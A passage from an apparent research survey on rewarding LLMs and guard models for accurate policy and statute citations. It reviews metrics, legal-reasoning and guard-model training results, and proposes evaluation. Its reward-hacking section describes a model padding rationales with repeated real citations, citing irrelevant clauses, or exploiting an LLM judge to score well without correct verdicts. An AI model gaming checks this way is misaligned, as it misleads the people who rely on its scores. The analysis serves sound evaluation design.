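Support is an average F1 score based on an LLM judge's assessment of each claim and its citations. Existence is the share of cited passages that the system retrieved. A report in which every claim cites a retrieved but irrelevant passage would therefore still score 0.4 out of 1.

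*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights. It instructs the judge to choose "fully supported" if the passage supports most of the information in a statement. By that standard, "users must not publish a person's home address" might get full marks for citing clause 4.1, although the statement leaves out consent. This reward would therefore do little to teach a model to include the conditions that decide many cases.

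*SelfCite* (2025) comes closer to rewarding dependence. A citation scores well if the model's statement becomes less likely when the cited sentences are removed from the source text, and stays likely when only those sentences are kept. This is a form of the leave-one-out method described earlier, so it has the same problem with facts the model can state without the source. It also improves the choice of citation for a statement but does not correct the statement if it is wrong.

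Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report how such rewards affect legal verdicts in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on written examples of legal reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They mainly rewarded correct results on tasks such as predicting charges and sentences. Six extra rewards included checks on format and style, whether cited statutes exist, and whether the conclusion is consistent with those statutes. The table gives the average score on a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases.

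| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written examples only | 0.7667 |
| Main rewards added | 0.7684 |
| Main rewards and all six extra rewards at once | 0.7671 |
| Main rewards and the extra rewards one at a time | 0.7786 |

Adding all the extra rewards at once barely helped. In the last row, the program added them one at a time. It used each reward until the score on a separate set of cases stopped improving, then restored the best version of the model so far before moving on to the next. This raised the score for applying the right statutory provisions from 0.667 to 0.689, but the score for predicting the criminal charge barely changed (0.975 to 0.974). Charge prediction had little room to improve, but the result still shows that citations can get better without better verdicts.

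A guard model can earn a reward for naming the right clauses. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard* (a different system from the ADAGUARD mentioned earlier), train a model to read a policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, write an analysis, and list every rule the agent broke. For the neighbour's post, the correct list is clauses 4.1 and 7.3, and these answers would earn:

| Clauses named | Reward |
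|---|---|
| 4.1 and 7.3 | 1 |
| 7.3 and 4.1, in the wrong order | 0.875 |
| 4.1 only | 0.33 |
| 6.1 only, or none | −0.5 |
| 4.9, which doesn't exist | −1 |

The reward therefore depends on whether the cited clause exists and whether it is the right one, but not on whether the written analysis is true. A model could get full marks while falsely claiming that clause 4.1 bans any mention of a private individual.

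The results were mixed. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the share of cases with an exactly correct list rose from 76.2% to 77.1% on Feng and colleagues' own test, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on another benchmark, DynaBench. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 77.2% to 76.6% on Feng and colleagues' test and rose from 63.4% to 63.7% on DynaBench. The evaluation software changed between the earlier and later measurements, so the rewards may not have caused differences this small.

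The training data may matter more than the reward. Feng and colleagues included cases where the agent's actions stay the same but the policy changes, which can change the correct verdict. When it does, a model can't get both versions right by looking only at the actions. This is the most direct attempt here to teach a model to base its verdict on the rules, but the researchers score each case separately in their main results, which don't show how often the model gets both versions right.

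### Learning to satisfy the checker

A model trained to pass a check may find an easier way to pass than the one its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for citing statutes that exist might just repeat real ones. Hu and colleagues warn that combining several rewards can lead to reward hacking. They meant their schedule to suppress it by retiring each extra reward once that reward stops improving results.

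Repeating citations can raise a score even if the reward is the percentage of citations that exist. Suppose a rationale cites two real clauses and one invented one, which scores 67%. If it repeats the real ones until it has 12 citations, it scores 92%, although the invented clause is still there. Counting each clause once prevents this, but the model might then raise its score another way, such as by citing real clauses that have nothing to do with the case.

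Checks that rely on an LLM judge are harder to repair, because nobody has a full list of what the judge will accept. When Wang and colleagues replaced ConsisGuard's activation stage with a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the consistency score for prompts rose from 9.36 to 9.65, but F1 fell from 81.58 to 80.69. The model may have exploited the judge, but a model can also be perfectly consistent and still misjudge the text. Either way, choosing the version with the highest consistency score can mean choosing the one with worse verdicts.

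An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* cites evidence that a weak supervisor can improve a stronger model if its rewards point in the right direction on average. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If a judge accepts every summary of clause 4.1 that omits consent, training will favour that omission each time.

### What would count as success

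A platform that trains a model to give better citations should test it on something the training didn't reward. The crossed benchmark described earlier is well suited to this, because a model can't solve it without combining the rule with the facts. Comparing that result with the citation scores helps to explain what changed:

| Citation scores | Rule-change scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
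| Higher | Higher | The model applies the rules more reliably and cites them better. |
| Higher | Unchanged | The model has learned to write citations that pass the checks. |
| Unchanged | Higher | The verdicts depend more on the rules, but the citations don't reflect this. |

The second outcome is plausible because the guard model LPG usually cited the right rule but often kept its verdict when testers removed that rule.

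The test rules should come from subjects left out of training. Otherwise, a model trained on altered policies could memorise the usual alterations, such as a higher spending limit, without learning to read new ones. The platform should also use a different judge from the one that supplied the rewards, have people check a sample, and count the citations in each rationale to catch padding.

The comparison also has to account for unanswered cases. Suppose the original model answers all 100 test cases and gets 80 right, while the trained model answers only 80 and gets 68 right. The trained model's accuracy on the cases it answers is 85%, compared with 80% for the original. But if the original model skipped its 20 least confident cases, and it had gotten 12 of those wrong, its accuracy on the other 80 would be 90% (72 right).
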